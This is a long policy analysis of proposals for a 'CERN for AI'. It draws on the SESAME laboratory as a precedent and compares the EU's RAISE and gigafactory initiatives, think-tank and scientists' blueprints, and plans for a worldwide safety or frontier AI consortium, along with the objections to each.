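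The laboratory has continued to operate through the wars affecting its members, according to AsiaNews' *SESAME*, but it is less clear who has been using it. A country can remain a member even when its scientists cannot travel, and Eco-Business' *Iran's scientists face growing isolation amid war* describes Iranian researchers as more cut off than before. Other countries still want to take part. Iraq became the first associate member after all eight member governments approved, according to CERN, so Israel and Iran both consented. Germany signed an agreement to become an associate member on 11 September 2026, the Jordanian news site Khaberni reported.

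### A useful but small laboratory

SESAME received 1,038 research proposals from 45 countries in its first eight years of calls, according to Lausi and colleagues. Recently it has received about 150 every six months, and reviewers generally approve 50–60% of them. The first paper based on work at SESAME appeared in June 2019, and by 12 March 2025 there were 133. CERN's four main LHC experiments submitted almost twice as many papers in 2025 alone, though CERN is far larger. In 2025 SESAME had five working beamlines and room for more than 20.

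Researchers at SESAME study breast cancer, catalysts for fuel cells, and soil pollution near a Jordanian steel factory. One team has shown that X-rays could be used to read papyri too fragile to unroll. Serdar Altın, a Turkish physicist, told Horizons that SESAME's technology is less advanced than that of Soleil, the French synchrotron, but that time on its equipment is easier to get. He thought the main problem for science in the region was funding, not politics.

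SESAME has done less to bring enemies together. In Jordan News' *Synchrotron facility succeeds as a peacemaker*, Andrea Lausi of SESAME said that the large majority of proposals each come from a single university or research group, although one came jointly from Palestine, Cyprus and Turkey. During the pandemic, the laboratory let scientists from member countries take part by mail. Taking part by mail keeps research going when people can't travel, but removes the personal contact that SESAME's founders wanted.

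Some users don't want that contact. One scientist told Rungius and colleagues that Israelis had the right to work at SESAME but that he would not collaborate with them. He also said that a group had walked out of a users' meeting when an Israeli spoke. Gorfman, by contrast, shared a guest house with an Iranian researcher and enjoyed working with an Egyptian scientist on the staff. But he had also worked with Iranians in Europe for years, and he called SESAME "a drop in the ocean" for peace. Lausi and colleagues, two of whom hold senior positions at SESAME, concede that its aim of bringing the region's people together "remains elusive".

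### Holding enemies together when little is at stake

SESAME supports part of the case for CERN's model by showing that enemies can belong to the same laboratory as full members. Hostile governments have shared a council with equal votes for more than two decades, through assassinations and open war, although any of them could have left with little loss for most of that time. The Soviet Union and later Russia, by contrast, never had a vote at CERN.

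They have had little reason to leave, however. A full share costs less than $1 million a year, and Iran has often been unable to pay even that. All the results are public, so no member can use SESAME to get ahead of another, and Israel's scientists have access to better machines in Europe. When some German scientists objected in the early 2000s that the accelerator could make material for nuclear weapons, Schopper replied that it could not produce nearly enough plutonium for a bomb. Germany would hardly have sent the parts to a laboratory with both Israel and Iran on its council if he had been wrong. SESAME's members have never had to share anything with real military value, so it is unknown whether they would stay together if they did.

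The closest equivalent in AI would be a shared computing centre for countries that cannot afford their own, open to all their researchers and limited to work they could publish. Rivals might well stay in such a centre. But it would have to open sooner than SESAME did, 13 years after its formal creation, because with a delay that long, AI chips bought at the start would be out of date long before the centre opened.

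A frontier laboratory for the United States and China would lack two of the conditions that have helped SESAME. The two countries would have a great deal to gain by keeping the results from each other. Europe could also cover many of SESAME's costs when its members did not pay, but no outside patron is rich enough to do the same for the world's two largest economies.

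## The European Union's plans for a CERN for AI

The European Union has the money that SESAME lacked, and its 27 members already share a budget and a court. The idea of a CERN for AI has also advanced further in official EU policy than anywhere else. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, who was seeking a second term as president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, promised to propose "a European AI Research Council where we can pool all of our resources". She compared this to the approach taken with CERN, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*.

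The promise could mean a funding body, a new institute or a laboratory. Research councils, such as the existing European Research Council, normally give out grants and have no laboratories of their own. Three months earlier, scientists chosen by Europe's academies had advised the Commission to create a new institute for AI in science, according to acatech's *We need a new European institute for AI in science* (2024). The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, hoped for a laboratory that could compete with the leading American companies. The Commission has so far produced something closer to a grant programme.

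### What the Commission has set up

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, von der Leyen said that she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI", as Hoos and Irgens recall. The Commission then applied the comparison to its planned AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres. It has since invited bids for up to seven of them. The public contribution is up to €10 billion, and the Commission expects this to attract at least €20 billion more, according to Dimitris Koukoulopoulos (2026), in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*

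The comparison moved to a different project in October 2025, when the European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) announced the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE). EURAXESS, an EU website for researchers, described RAISE as a virtual institute envisioned as a "CERN for AI" in *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025).

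The European Commission launched a RAISE pilot in Copenhagen on 3 November 2025, with €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. According to its *Commission launches 'Resource for AI Science in Europe'* (2025), €75 million of this will fund doctoral and research networks to train and attract researchers. Horizon Europe will also pay €600 million for computing time at the gigafactories, so that scientists don't have to compete with companies for it.

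The part of the pilot that most resembles a laboratory is a small one, a single call for proposals that offers €17 million to help leading research institutes form a "virtual European AI institute", according to Fördermittelkompass' *Apply AI*. Applicants must already have their own buildings and research teams, as CORDIS's *Apply AI* explains, so the money links existing laboratories rather than creating a new one.

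RAISE has no founding treaty or member states of its own. Its resources are meant for researchers across the EU and in countries associated with the EU's research programmes, according to the Western Balkans Info Hub's *Resource for Artificial Intelligence Science in Europe (RAISE)*. A summary in DevelopmentAid's *Apply AI* suggests that organisations established in China cannot apply for the €17 million. CERN still has users from Chinese institutes, so RAISE may be less open to China than CERN is.

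The Commission has been slow to decide who will run RAISE. The Centre for Future Generations' *The RAISE trilemma* expected key decisions to need the support of at least 14 of the 27 member states. In June 2026 the Commission advertised for an advisory board of 10–15 academics, according to the Global Young Academy's *The European Commission is looking for AI experts*. ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026) noted that RAISE was still in its pilot phase at the end of August.

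On 15 October 2026 RAISE opened an online hub where researchers can look for data, computing power and expertise, according to EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026). A discussion forum and an observatory accompany it. The Commission also invited companies and foundations to contribute models, computing capacity, software or money. The first to pledge included Nvidia, Google DeepMind, the French AI company Mistral and the drugmaker Sanofi, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). CERN itself became a partner under the same scheme when it agreed with Mistral to develop what the Commission describes as the largest foundation model in physics, a general model that physicists can adapt to many tasks.

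### A more ambitious design

The Centre for Future Generations published its blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*, in early 2025, a week after OpenAI and its partners announced the Stargate data centre project in the United States. The centre wants an institution for "trustworthy general-purpose AI" that would strengthen Europe's economy and security from the start and eventually be capable of responsibly advancing the world's most powerful AI systems.

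The think tank puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. Per year, that is about eight times what CERN's member states pay. The RAISE pilot amounts to about 0.3% of the three-year total. Most of the money would presumably go on computing. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, matching the leading companies by 2026 would probably take about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, on no more than five linked campuses. The EU already had a network of smaller supercomputers called AI Factories, but each could spend at most €400 million on computing, enough for about 5,000 of these chips.

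The blueprint bases its research methods less on CERN than on ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had recommended the ARPA model in a report on Europe's competitiveness. ARPA-style agencies let programme directors freely choose ambitious projects and assemble teams for them. They avoid hiring researchers full-time so that they can draw on people from many places and change direction easily.

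The Centre for Future Generations thought this would not suit all of the work, so it proposed two tracks that could run side by side with different security requirements. On the first, programme directors would collaborate openly with universities and companies. On the second, the institution's own staff would work closely together on projects that need tighter security or a rapid exchange of ideas. The most sensitive assets would be new algorithms and model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who stole them could run the model. Security would have to become stricter as the models became more capable.

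A board representing the member countries would protect the institution's mission and keep ultimate control. Two independent boards of experts would advise it, one on whether the work still served the mission and the other on scaling up and deploying models. The founding members would be the countries of the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area, and trusted research partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join later at different levels of membership, so the institution could expand without giving every new member its most sensitive technology.

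Companies would share the cost with the EU and the member countries by contributing to the core budget as strategic partners and paying for particular programmes. The institution would also earn money by licensing technology and renting out computing capacity. The Centre for Future Generations argues that close ties with industry are necessary because the EU is bad at turning research into products.

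The CERN for AI would be a Joint Undertaking, a type of partnership that the EU can create under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. EU governments can set one up by adopting a regulation, so national parliaments would not have to ratify a new treaty. This could save time, although CERN's treaty took effect only a year after its founders signed it.

The design keeps CERN's central idea of pooling money and talent but drops much of the rest of CERN's model. Unlike CERN, the new institution would pursue commercial success and European security, keep some results secret and take some of its funding from companies. These changes follow fairly directly from the aim of competing in frontier AI.

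Private funding is the most debatable change. A company that helped pay for a model would probably want early access or a say in its release, and the members might agree if they needed more of the company's money. Leaving ultimate control with governments reduces this risk, but the risk would be smaller if governments paid for everything themselves, as CERN's members mostly do.

The bigger problem is that 2026 is almost over and nobody has created the institution. Europe may still spend about as much as the blueprint proposed, since public and private funding for the gigafactories should total around €30 billion. But that money would pay for up to seven computing centres, without a laboratory that has its own researchers to use them.

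### Six reasons for CERN's success

Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens are the chair and deputy chair of CAIRNE, a network of European AI laboratories. They complain that the Commission's initiatives contain no "CERN model". To support this, they list six attributes that CAIRNE believes made CERN successful. The table applies them to the Commission's initiatives and, for comparison, to the Centre for Future Generations' blueprint.

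| Attribute of CERN | RAISE and the gigafactories | Centre for Future Generations' blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental organisation founded by treaty | No; programmes under EU law | No; a Joint Undertaking under EU law |
| Independent of industry, single states and the Commission; only public funding | No; the Commission leads, and companies contribute | Partly; member countries have control, but companies help pay |
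| A scientific and a political delegate from each member | No; academics only advise | Partly; a board for member countries and separate boards for experts |
| Substantial, stable, long-term funding | Not yet; RAISE is a pilot, and its future depends on the 2028–2034 EU budget | Substantial, but with an estimate for only three years |
| One physical location | No; spread across Europe | Partly; up to five campuses |
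| Visiting scientists who take their knowledge home | Partly; research and doctoral networks | Partly; joint work with universities and companies |

Hoos and Irgens are right that the Commission has not created anything like CERN. RAISE comes closest on training and exchange, but CAIRNE wants scientists to spend time together in one place. Their argument about independence has become stronger since they made it in early 2026, because RAISE now relies partly on gifts from Nvidia and Google DeepMind. The donors must show support beyond their direct commercial interests, but an initiative meant to make Europe less dependent on American technology will still use American companies' products.

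AI may not need all six attributes. Stable funding is probably the most important, since good researchers with offers from companies are unlikely to join an institute that may close in three years. Having both scientific and political delegates may matter less than CAIRNE suggests, since at CERN both are often civil servants, and governments largely determined the Council's decision on Russia.

The case for a single location is mixed. Particle physicists have to share a site because there is only one Large Hadron Collider, but AI researchers can use a data centre remotely. However, people who work in the same building learn faster from one another, and a valuable model is easier to guard in one place than in many. The Centre for Future Generations later warned that without more focus RAISE could end up being "everything and nothing at once". It recommended a compromise in which RAISE would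 become an independent institution with a central hub for basic AI research and a network of programmes elsewhere.

CAIRNE's list also leaves out CERN's field, particle physics. CERN can plan decades ahead partly because no company wants to build a rival collider. An AI laboratory could copy all six attributes and still fall behind companies that had more money and released a new model every few months.

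### The Commission's case

The Commission's main argument for a distributed institute is that it would serve more people. Maria Cristina Russo, a director in its research department, said that RAISE would give a biologist in Copenhagen, a climate scientist in Warsaw and a humanities scholar in Rome access to large-scale AI, according to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*. This aim is reasonable if the obstacle is that most scientists cannot get enough computing power or help. A central laboratory might do less for them, especially those in poorer member states that would be unlikely to host it.

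The Commission also argues that RAISE should be built in phases because the technology and scientists' needs are changing quickly. A pilot commits governments to little, and they can still expand it in the next long-term budget. The pilot is also only part of the planned spending, as the Commission aims to double Horizon Europe's annual investment in AI to more than €3 billion, over twice what CERN's members pay each year. However, that money goes to many separate projects, so it cannot buy what a concentrated budget of the same size could.

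Von der Leyen's original wording also supports the Commission's case. She promised a research council that would pool resources, and a network that distributes grants and computing time arguably qualifies. But she then called it a CERN, which led people to expect a laboratory. If the Commission had called RAISE a shared research service, much of the criticism would probably have been about its small budget.

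Russo's claim about Europe's rivals is weaker. She said the aim was to outpace the United States and China, which she described as strong in AI but lacking a strategy or dedicated actions for AI in science. American companies evidently didn't need a government strategy to get ahead. Less than a year after she spoke, OpenAI announced that it had used an unreleased model to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

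### What scientists proposed in 2026

In August 2026, Italian news sites reported that Giorgio Parisi, who shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics, had proposed a European CERN for AI. Zazoom's *Una proposta innovativa* (2026), which summarises a commentary in Bergamonews, noted that the proposal had no timetable or budget. The proposal dates back to *A Manifesto for the creation of a European Center for AI* (Contucci, Parisi and colleagues, 2025), which its promoters presented at a round table in Bologna on 9 October 2025.

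The manifesto calls for a non-profit centre with a small permanent staff, visiting scientists and a physical hub. Its researchers would mainly try to explain how AI works, as thermodynamics explained the steam engine. They would also study AI's risks and develop models that need less data and computing power. The centre would publish its software openly unless doing so endangered the public. CERN has seldom needed such an exception, but Contucci and colleagues' proposal keeps far more of CERN's scientific character than the Centre for Future Generations' proposal does.

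The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell, who disagree about how dangerous AI is but evidently agree that Europe needs more public research on it. Luciano Maiani, a former head of CERN, also signed, but the manifesto does not name CERN as its model, and its design differs from CERN's. The governing board would represent "stakeholders" and scientists, and the manifesto does not mention giving each state a vote. The money would come from several kinds of source. Without a treaty or assured contributions, the centre could struggle to stay independent for long.

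The comparison with CERN became prominent as Parisi sought political support. At a meeting of the Accademia dei Lincei, Italy's national academy, he argued that AI research had moved dramatically from public institutions to companies, which had reduced democratic oversight. The universities minister, Anna Maria Bernini, fully supported the plan and promised to promote it in Brussels. She also called it consistent with Italy's existing supercomputer and AI Factories, so it is not entirely clear whether she wants a new institution or wants to rename the existing ones.

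Parisi has also discussed the idea with Elly Schlein, the leader of the centre-left Democratic Party, and called a European centre a democratic necessity, according to La Repubblica's *Il Nobel Parisi dialoga con Schlein*. Umbria 24's *Un Cern dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) reported that the proposal was discussed again in September, at a University of Perugia conference in Gubbio on research free from the pressure to reach the market within three years. No government appears to have promised money for it.

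Koukoulopoulos, a mathematician at the University of Montreal, made a more specific proposal on fellow mathematician Terence Tao's blog in September 2026. He wants governments to fund frontier AI systems for academic research. Every researcher would have free basic access, and those with larger projects would apply for more computing power and teams of AI agents, much as physicists apply for time on an accelerator.

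Koukoulopoulos gives four reasons for not leaving this to companies. Some research uses confidential data that needs strong protection. Scientists also put unpublished ideas into their prompts and need to trust that a company's models won't reuse them, a concern that had come up in the dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. Companies have an incentive to produce spectacular results quickly, whereas science also needs careful checking, proper credit and human understanding. Finally, companies keep their strongest models for themselves and a few collaborators.

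Koukoulopoulos illustrates the danger with the case of Julia Stadlmann, who spent two years improving a record about the gaps between prime numbers that had stood for over a decade. People using AI beat her result within days. He does not think anyone should have held back the stronger result, but he worries that young scientists will lose years of work to organisations with far greater resources. He hopes that public access would make the competition less unequal.

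Koukoulopoulos is persuasive about the problem, but a public system would protect unpublished ideas only if researchers used it, and many would go back to a company's model if it were much better. Governments would therefore need to train a model near the frontier, which would cost far more than RAISE has, or buy one from the companies he wants to depend on less. He accepts that a public system could not stop companies from pursuing scientific results themselves.

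Koukoulopoulos sees an opportunity for the EU and Canada to build such a system together. Canada has committed C$2 billion over five years to its own AI computing capacity, and in September von der Leyen proposed making the country the EU's first "associate member". The Centre for Future Generations had also named Canada as a possible founder.

### Rivals outside and friends inside

A laboratory for the EU and friendly countries would avoid the central difficulty in the proposals for a worldwide laboratory, which is how the United States and China could share a frontier model. It would also be closer than a laboratory for rivals to the CERN of 1954, which was a group of mostly friendly European states trying to catch up with larger powers.

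The laboratory would still depend on the rivals it excluded. The Centre for Future Generations' plan relies on American chips, and the United States could refuse to sell them. The laboratory would then be unable to train its next model, even without a dispute among its members.

Disputes can also arise between friendly countries. Britain and Switzerland, which are both on the Centre for Future Generations' list of founders, lost their access to ITER after 2020 because of changes in their relations with the EU. If the laboratory were an EU Joint Undertaking, a dispute about trade or migration might endanger their access again, after they had helped to pay for the models. They would be wise to ask for a guarantee in advance. Among EU members the opposite problem could arise, since the EU's treaties allow the others to suspend a member's voting rights but not to expel it. A government that the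 others no longer trusted with a powerful model could be almost as hard to remove as Russia is from ITER.

The EU's plans mostly give up the aim of governing AI internationally, and RAISE never had it. The Centre for Future Generations hopes that partnerships with trusted countries would spread responsible practices, and argues that Europe will struggle to shape AI without taking part in its development. The argument has some merit, because governments that employ people who have trained large models would know better what to ask of companies. American and Chinese developers could also adopt safety methods that a European laboratory published, but they would not have to. If the laboratory also trained frontier models, they might see it mainly as another competitor and have one more reason to hurry.

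## Proposals for a worldwide AI laboratory, and the objections to them

The EU's plans leave out the United States and China, which have most of the leading AI companies. Proposals for a worldwide laboratory would include both countries, or at least allow them to join. Some of the proposed laboratories would only study how to make AI safe, while others would build frontier AI.

### A shared laboratory for AI safety

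Lewis Ho and colleagues, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN and ITER. It would have its own engineers and a great deal of compute, and would recruit leading experts to work out how to make advanced AI reliable and hard to misuse. It would study the most capable models under agreements with the companies that own them.

Governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, so Ho and colleagues expect the United States, Britain, AI companies and civil society groups to start the project. They say membership should broaden later so that developers around the world take notice of the results. The project would publish what it learned about safety, while its members could jointly own any commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply.

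The project is meant to reduce danger by increasing safety research. Such research is a public good. Every developer can use a published method, no matter who paid for it, so each has some reason to let others pay.

The Chatham House proposal is similar but covers more kinds of harm, including bias and damage to society. Its laboratory would produce robustness tests for models, tools for auditing them and data for detecting bias. This work would require access to the companies' training data as well as their models. Researchers from countries with little computing power could use its facilities.

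Chatham House also says CERN's Council protects against the actions of individual states, and cites the suspension of Russia's observer status in 2022. This is a weak example because Russia had no vote to lose and a full member would be much harder to remove.

A quarrel between governments would do limited damage to a safety laboratory, because most of its results would be public and a departing state would have no frontier model to take with it. A greater risk would be losing access to the companies' models, which the companies could end on their own or because the American government told them to.

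### A joint project to build frontier AI

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single institution with a legal monopoly on advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition but often means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Only the consortium could train models with more than a set amount of compute, though companies could still make narrower systems, for example to read medical scans or detect fraud. *Taking control* (2023) makes the same proposal, presenting it as a way to give the world democratic oversight of a dangerous technology.

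The ban on other developers is at least as important to this plan as the laboratory. Member states would order cloud computing companies to block any training run above the limit and check one another's enforcement. They would also track advanced chips and refuse to export them to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of a trillion trillion (10^24) operations. OpenAI's GPT-4, released earlier that year, had taken about 20 times as many, according to Haydn Belfield's figures in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The ban would therefore have stopped work companies were already doing.

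The consortium's scientists would first try to build models that were as capable as existing ones and that they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly make the models more capable. If they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence so far for safer designs.

Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, would build on the existing companies. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, imagines a small but growing coalition of companies and countries that combines its most advanced work in four overlapping steps:

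1. Design and build highly secure chips and data centres.
2. Pool safety research, and agree on rules and acceptable risks for going further.
3. Combine computing power, engineers and trade secrets to build AI far beyond human intelligence.
4. Distribute the benefits, including weaker versions of the AI, around the world.

Security comes first because a coalition that pooled its secrets too early would create a more powerful model that others could steal. Participants could commit gradually. One company might contribute 1% of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its contribution to 3%. Participants could also sign pledges that took effect only when enough others had signed.

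| | Multinational AGI Consortium | Brundage's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Any country; the United States and China might lead | The United States first, with close allies and countries that make chips or chipmaking equipment; China later; eventually every country |
| Who supplies compute and models | Member states support one secure site in a neutral country such as Singapore, or fewer than ten linked laboratories | Companies and governments contribute growing shares of their own |
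| Who sees the research | Vetted scientists working in separate groups | Outside scientists see much of it, but model weights and perhaps some methods stay secret |
| Who gets the benefits | All members, beginning with scientific discoveries | Everyone, through published discoveries and access to models |
| How it should reduce danger | Nobody else may train advanced AI | A long lead gives the project time to deal with safety problems |

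The plans differ most over China. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that China and the United States could champion the consortium together. Brundage would start without China but would not put off the question of including it for long, because China is strong in AI and the chip industry relies on Taiwan. He sees a serious possibility that both China and the United States will take part if the first step is open and goes well.

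Neither plan has rules for expelling a member or for who would keep the models if the project broke up. The consortium's members could stop selling chips to a country that violated the ban, but its scientists would keep what they had learned. The host country would have the models on its territory, so it might not stay neutral for long if two members went to war.

### The case for working together

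The simplest argument for a worldwide AI laboratory is cost, which was also a reason for founding CERN. Belfield estimated in 2024 that by 2030 a leading training run might need hundreds of billions of dollars and as much electricity as a city of a million people. Very few companies or countries could afford that alone. Even the United States has struggled to pay for big science by itself. Frazier recalls that the House of Representatives voted in 1992 to stop funding an American collider, while CERN was working on a similar one for almost an eighth of the price.

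Pooling would also make better use of scarce experts. Brundage points out that the best security engineer and the best safety researcher can each help only one company today, which may not be the one with the most capable AI. In a joint project they would work on the same model, and safety teams that now compete would look for flaws in each other's work.

Supporters of a joint frontier project mainly hope that it would slow the AI race. A company with close competitors risks losing its place if it delays a model to fix a safety problem. A project far ahead of everyone else would have time to fix it, and a reckless developer with much less compute could not easily catch up. This argument has some theoretical support. Sophia Hatz's review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes a model of technology races in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous.

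Everyone would be exposed to the risks of superhuman AI, so Brundage thinks everyone deserves some of the benefits, and that no company or government should decide alone how to develop it. Access to the laboratory's results could also persuade countries to accept limits on their own AI. States that would otherwise have no influence over the technology would get some say in it.

A public laboratory would depend less on companies, which have little commercial reason to provide free tools for finding faults in their products. Chatham House thinks a public body could provide such tools without having to make a profit. The laboratory would also offer researchers an alternative to working at a large technology company.

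Finally, a laboratory could bring together scientists from rival countries, as CERN and Serpukhov did during the Cold War. American and Chinese researchers who had tested the same model would at least share the same facts about what it could do. This benefit depends heavily on the laboratory's design. A safety laboratory with open seminars could provide it, but the Multinational AGI Consortium would keep scientists in separate groups, monitor their private lives and threaten them with prison for revealing secrets.

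### Dual use and secrecy

A laboratory that trained frontier AI could not follow CERN's publication rule, because its models would be dual-use. Belfield considers this the main flaw in the comparison with CERN and concludes that a joint American and Chinese project is "neither feasible nor desirable".

Even safety research can be risky to publish. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a method for getting the same ability from a smaller, more controllable model. If the consortium released the method, a company could apply it to its largest model and get a far more powerful one. They therefore want reviewers to check research before the consortium shares it, even with scientists from member countries.

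The usual reply is to keep only some things secret. Ho and colleagues note that researchers can develop many safety tests by sending questions to a model, without having a copy of it. Studying a model's inner workings requires its weights, but an older and less sensitive model may be good enough. Brundage would keep weights secret but leave most of the project open to outside scrutiny, because too much secrecy would make other countries suspect a race.

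This answer is convincing for a safety laboratory but less so for a frontier project, where someone has to work with the newest weights. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that secrets can be kept, and cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people. The example is a strange one, because Soviet spies penetrated the project. Hatz cites one historical study that concluded that key ideas in AI would leak to rivals even with that level of security.

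Security precautions could also defeat the purpose of a worldwide project. Belfield explains that secure government sites often admit only citizens and exclude people with close relatives in hostile countries. An international laboratory that applied such rules would turn away many of the scientists it was meant to bring together. If it relaxed the rules, any member country could place an informant on the staff.

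Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that including everyone conflicts with security. As a compromise, they propose letting many countries join the ban while far fewer people see the most advanced research. If scientists from a country such as China failed the security checks, that country would have given up its own frontier AI and would have to trust what others told it about what the consortium was building.

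### The companies' models, staff and money

Companies own the models that a safety laboratory would need to study. Chatham House notes that several companies have promised access to selected researchers, but doubts that these promises mean much unless the law requires access. Such a law would help, as the one requiring aerospace manufacturers to share safety information does. But only governments can pass laws, so an international laboratory would depend on the United States for access to American models, just as Russian physicists depended on CERN's members for access to the collider.

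Moving safety researchers out of the companies could also do harm. The researchers might understand the newest systems less well, and the companies would have fewer people to notice problems. Ho and colleagues suggest researchers could hold posts at both the laboratory and a company. This might work, although a person paid by a company may hesitate to publish something that damages it.

A frontier project would need much more from companies than access. Brundage suggests they might agree because a joint project could protect them from harsher regulation or nationalisation, bring them prestige, and let chipmakers sell to countries where export controls now block sales. He also suspects that governments would have to exempt the companies from competition law. These incentives seem more likely to attract a company that is falling behind than one that expects to win.

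Large AI computing projects would cost far more than CERN. The EU's planned gigafactories should cost more than 20 times what CERN's members pay in a year. A leading computing cluster in 2030 would cost more than CERN's members pay in 60 years, even at $100 billion, the low end of Belfield's forecast.

A safety laboratory could cost far less because it would study models that others had paid to train. The high cost of a frontier project is both an obstacle and the reason to share the expense. But Belfield accepts that the argument for sharing weakens if better algorithms make such huge clusters unnecessary.

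### Colliders take decades and AI changes in months

More than 10,000 scientists and engineers spent a decade designing and building the Large Hadron Collider, according to Chatham House. AI models go out of date much sooner. The Multinational AGI Consortium was to begin its experiments on GPT-4, which was several generations old by the end of 2026.

Construction need not take so long, because a laboratory can start with a small number of chips and add more. Agreement between governments is harder to speed up. Belfield expects companies to have bought the current generation of chips before a group of states settles its plans, so the states would have to order the next generation in advance.

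The consortium would instead ban everyone else from developing models above a compute limit. It could then take as long as it liked, provided the ban held. But the limit uses compute as a measure of capability, and Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a limit set in October 2023 would by now have to be about 40 times lower to stop equally capable models. It would then cover many more developers and be much harder to enforce.

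Hausenloy and colleagues foresee this and say the limit should fall over time. They acknowledge that they do not discuss whether governments would ever agree to the ban. Their paper is better read as a description of what a monopoly would require than as evidence that one is possible.

### Faster AI in fewer hands

A joint project might speed up the technology it is supposed to make safe. Brundage expects this in the third step. Companies seem to know different things, since they often surprise one another with new results. Combining their knowledge and chips would probably produce more capable AI. He wants the acceleration to wait until security and safety are in place, but believes even a fairly reckless joint project could be safer than leaving the companies to race.

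The plan thus depends on governments waiting for safety researchers to finish the second step. Governments that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars might not want to wait, particularly if a country outside the project was catching up. Brundage admits that outside competition would limit how long the project could pause.

A safety laboratory carries a milder form of the same risk. Hatz describes a theoretical model in which investment in safety can increase danger, because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. A laboratory could make each AI model safer while companies released more of them, faster. This doesn't mean that safety research is harmful overall.

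Concentrating AI in one place could also concentrate power. Sastry and colleagues list this among the risks of governing AI through computing power, and Brundage concedes that a badly designed project could make things much worse. He proposes centralising the technology while spreading out the decisions. Governments and the public would help set the rules for the AI's behaviour, more people would have to approve the riskiest decisions, and randomly chosen citizens might make some of them.

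CERN gives this idea some support, since the Council controls a unique machine without letting any one state dominate. But no member can use a collider to overpower the others. With superhuman AI, whoever physically controlled the computers might be able to ignore a vote. The rules would need technical controls behind them, such as chips that run only when several members approve. Belfield describes such chips but says engineers still have to develop them.

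Broad voting rights would also let a country with a secret AI project vote to slow down the joint one while its own caught up, Brundage warns. ITER's members can block one another's plans too, but none of them has a rival reactor that would benefit much from delay.

### Frazier's argument from CERN's history

Frazier doubts that governments would support an AI laboratory as fully as CERN's founders supported theirs. Those founders were neighbours with similar values, and they quickly agreed on a narrow purpose. Several closed their own particle physics laboratories and sent the money and staff to CERN. They also accepted automatic increases in their contributions, with no guarantee that CERN would spend the money in their countries.

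Governments today want to lead in AI and are unlikely to make similar sacrifices. American law, for example, bars even citizens of Japan, a close ally, from sensitive research that the United States sponsors. An AI laboratory's purpose would also be harder to define, since its members would have to decide whether it should only test models or also develop ways to fix them. Each added task could lose the laboratory a member's support.

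Frazier's argument goes too far as a general rule. The members of ITER and SESAME were much less friendly with one another than CERN's founders, and SESAME's were also much poorer, yet they set up joint laboratories. The argument is stronger for frontier AI, because ITER's members didn't have to give up their national fusion programmes and SESAME's had no synchrotrons of their own to close.

Frazier would prefer a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which scientists review existing research and 195 governments oversee the process. It would need no large computers, and scientists could stay in their own countries. But it would mainly summarise what others had found, so it could not fill gaps in safety research. It might also be slow. Reviewers sent in more than 142,000 comments on drafts of one IPCC report, and an equally thorough report on AI would be out of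 date before it appeared.

### Is a CERN for AI a distraction?

The critics who in 2026 called a CERN for AI a distraction make a broader objection. They think that AI could soon cause a catastrophe and that enforcement matters more than research in preventing one. On this view each version of the idea fails:

- **A merger of all the leading companies combined with a pause** would make AI safer, but is unrealistic. The companies' leaders are too competitive, and even smaller firms would resist losing their independence.
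- **A new public laboratory that builds its own models** is politically realistic, especially in Europe. Without a pause elsewhere it would stay two or three generations behind, and would do little for safety.
- **A safety research centre** is feasible too, but would have no power to make companies act on its findings.

The critics first want a treaty setting red lines that no developer may cross, followed by an inspecting body like the IAEA. They point out that the EU adopted its AI Act before officials had settled every technical threshold, and that governments agreed on the principle of protecting the ozone layer before working out detailed controls. The heads of leading AI companies have called for international oversight, so this approach may be more politically feasible than a merger.

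The argument is strong against the joint frontier project, which would need governments to agree on limits for everyone else and then share their most valuable technology. If they could agree on the limits, that alone would remove much of the danger. Hausenloy and colleagues implicitly accept that limits would come first, since they imagine national bans in the United States and a few other countries leading to a treaty and the consortium.

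The objection is weaker against a safety laboratory. A ban on AI that helps people make biological weapons can be enforced only if someone can test whether a model does so. National institutes and companies already develop such tests, so an international laboratory might not add much technically. But neither China nor the United States is likely to accept the other's verdict on its models, and both might trust tests more if their own scientists had helped design them.

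A treaty could also stop dangerous work without establishing how to resume it safely. If the ban was meant to be temporary, governments would need research to decide when to lift it. The critics might reply that companies would then have a strong reason to pay for that research themselves, though governments would still want independent checks on it.

The nuclear precedent gives weaker support than the critics suggest for agreeing on red lines before founding an institution. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave the agency's existing inspectors their most important job, did not open for signature until 1968. Either order can apparently work, so this history is no reason to delay an institution until governments have agreed on red lines.

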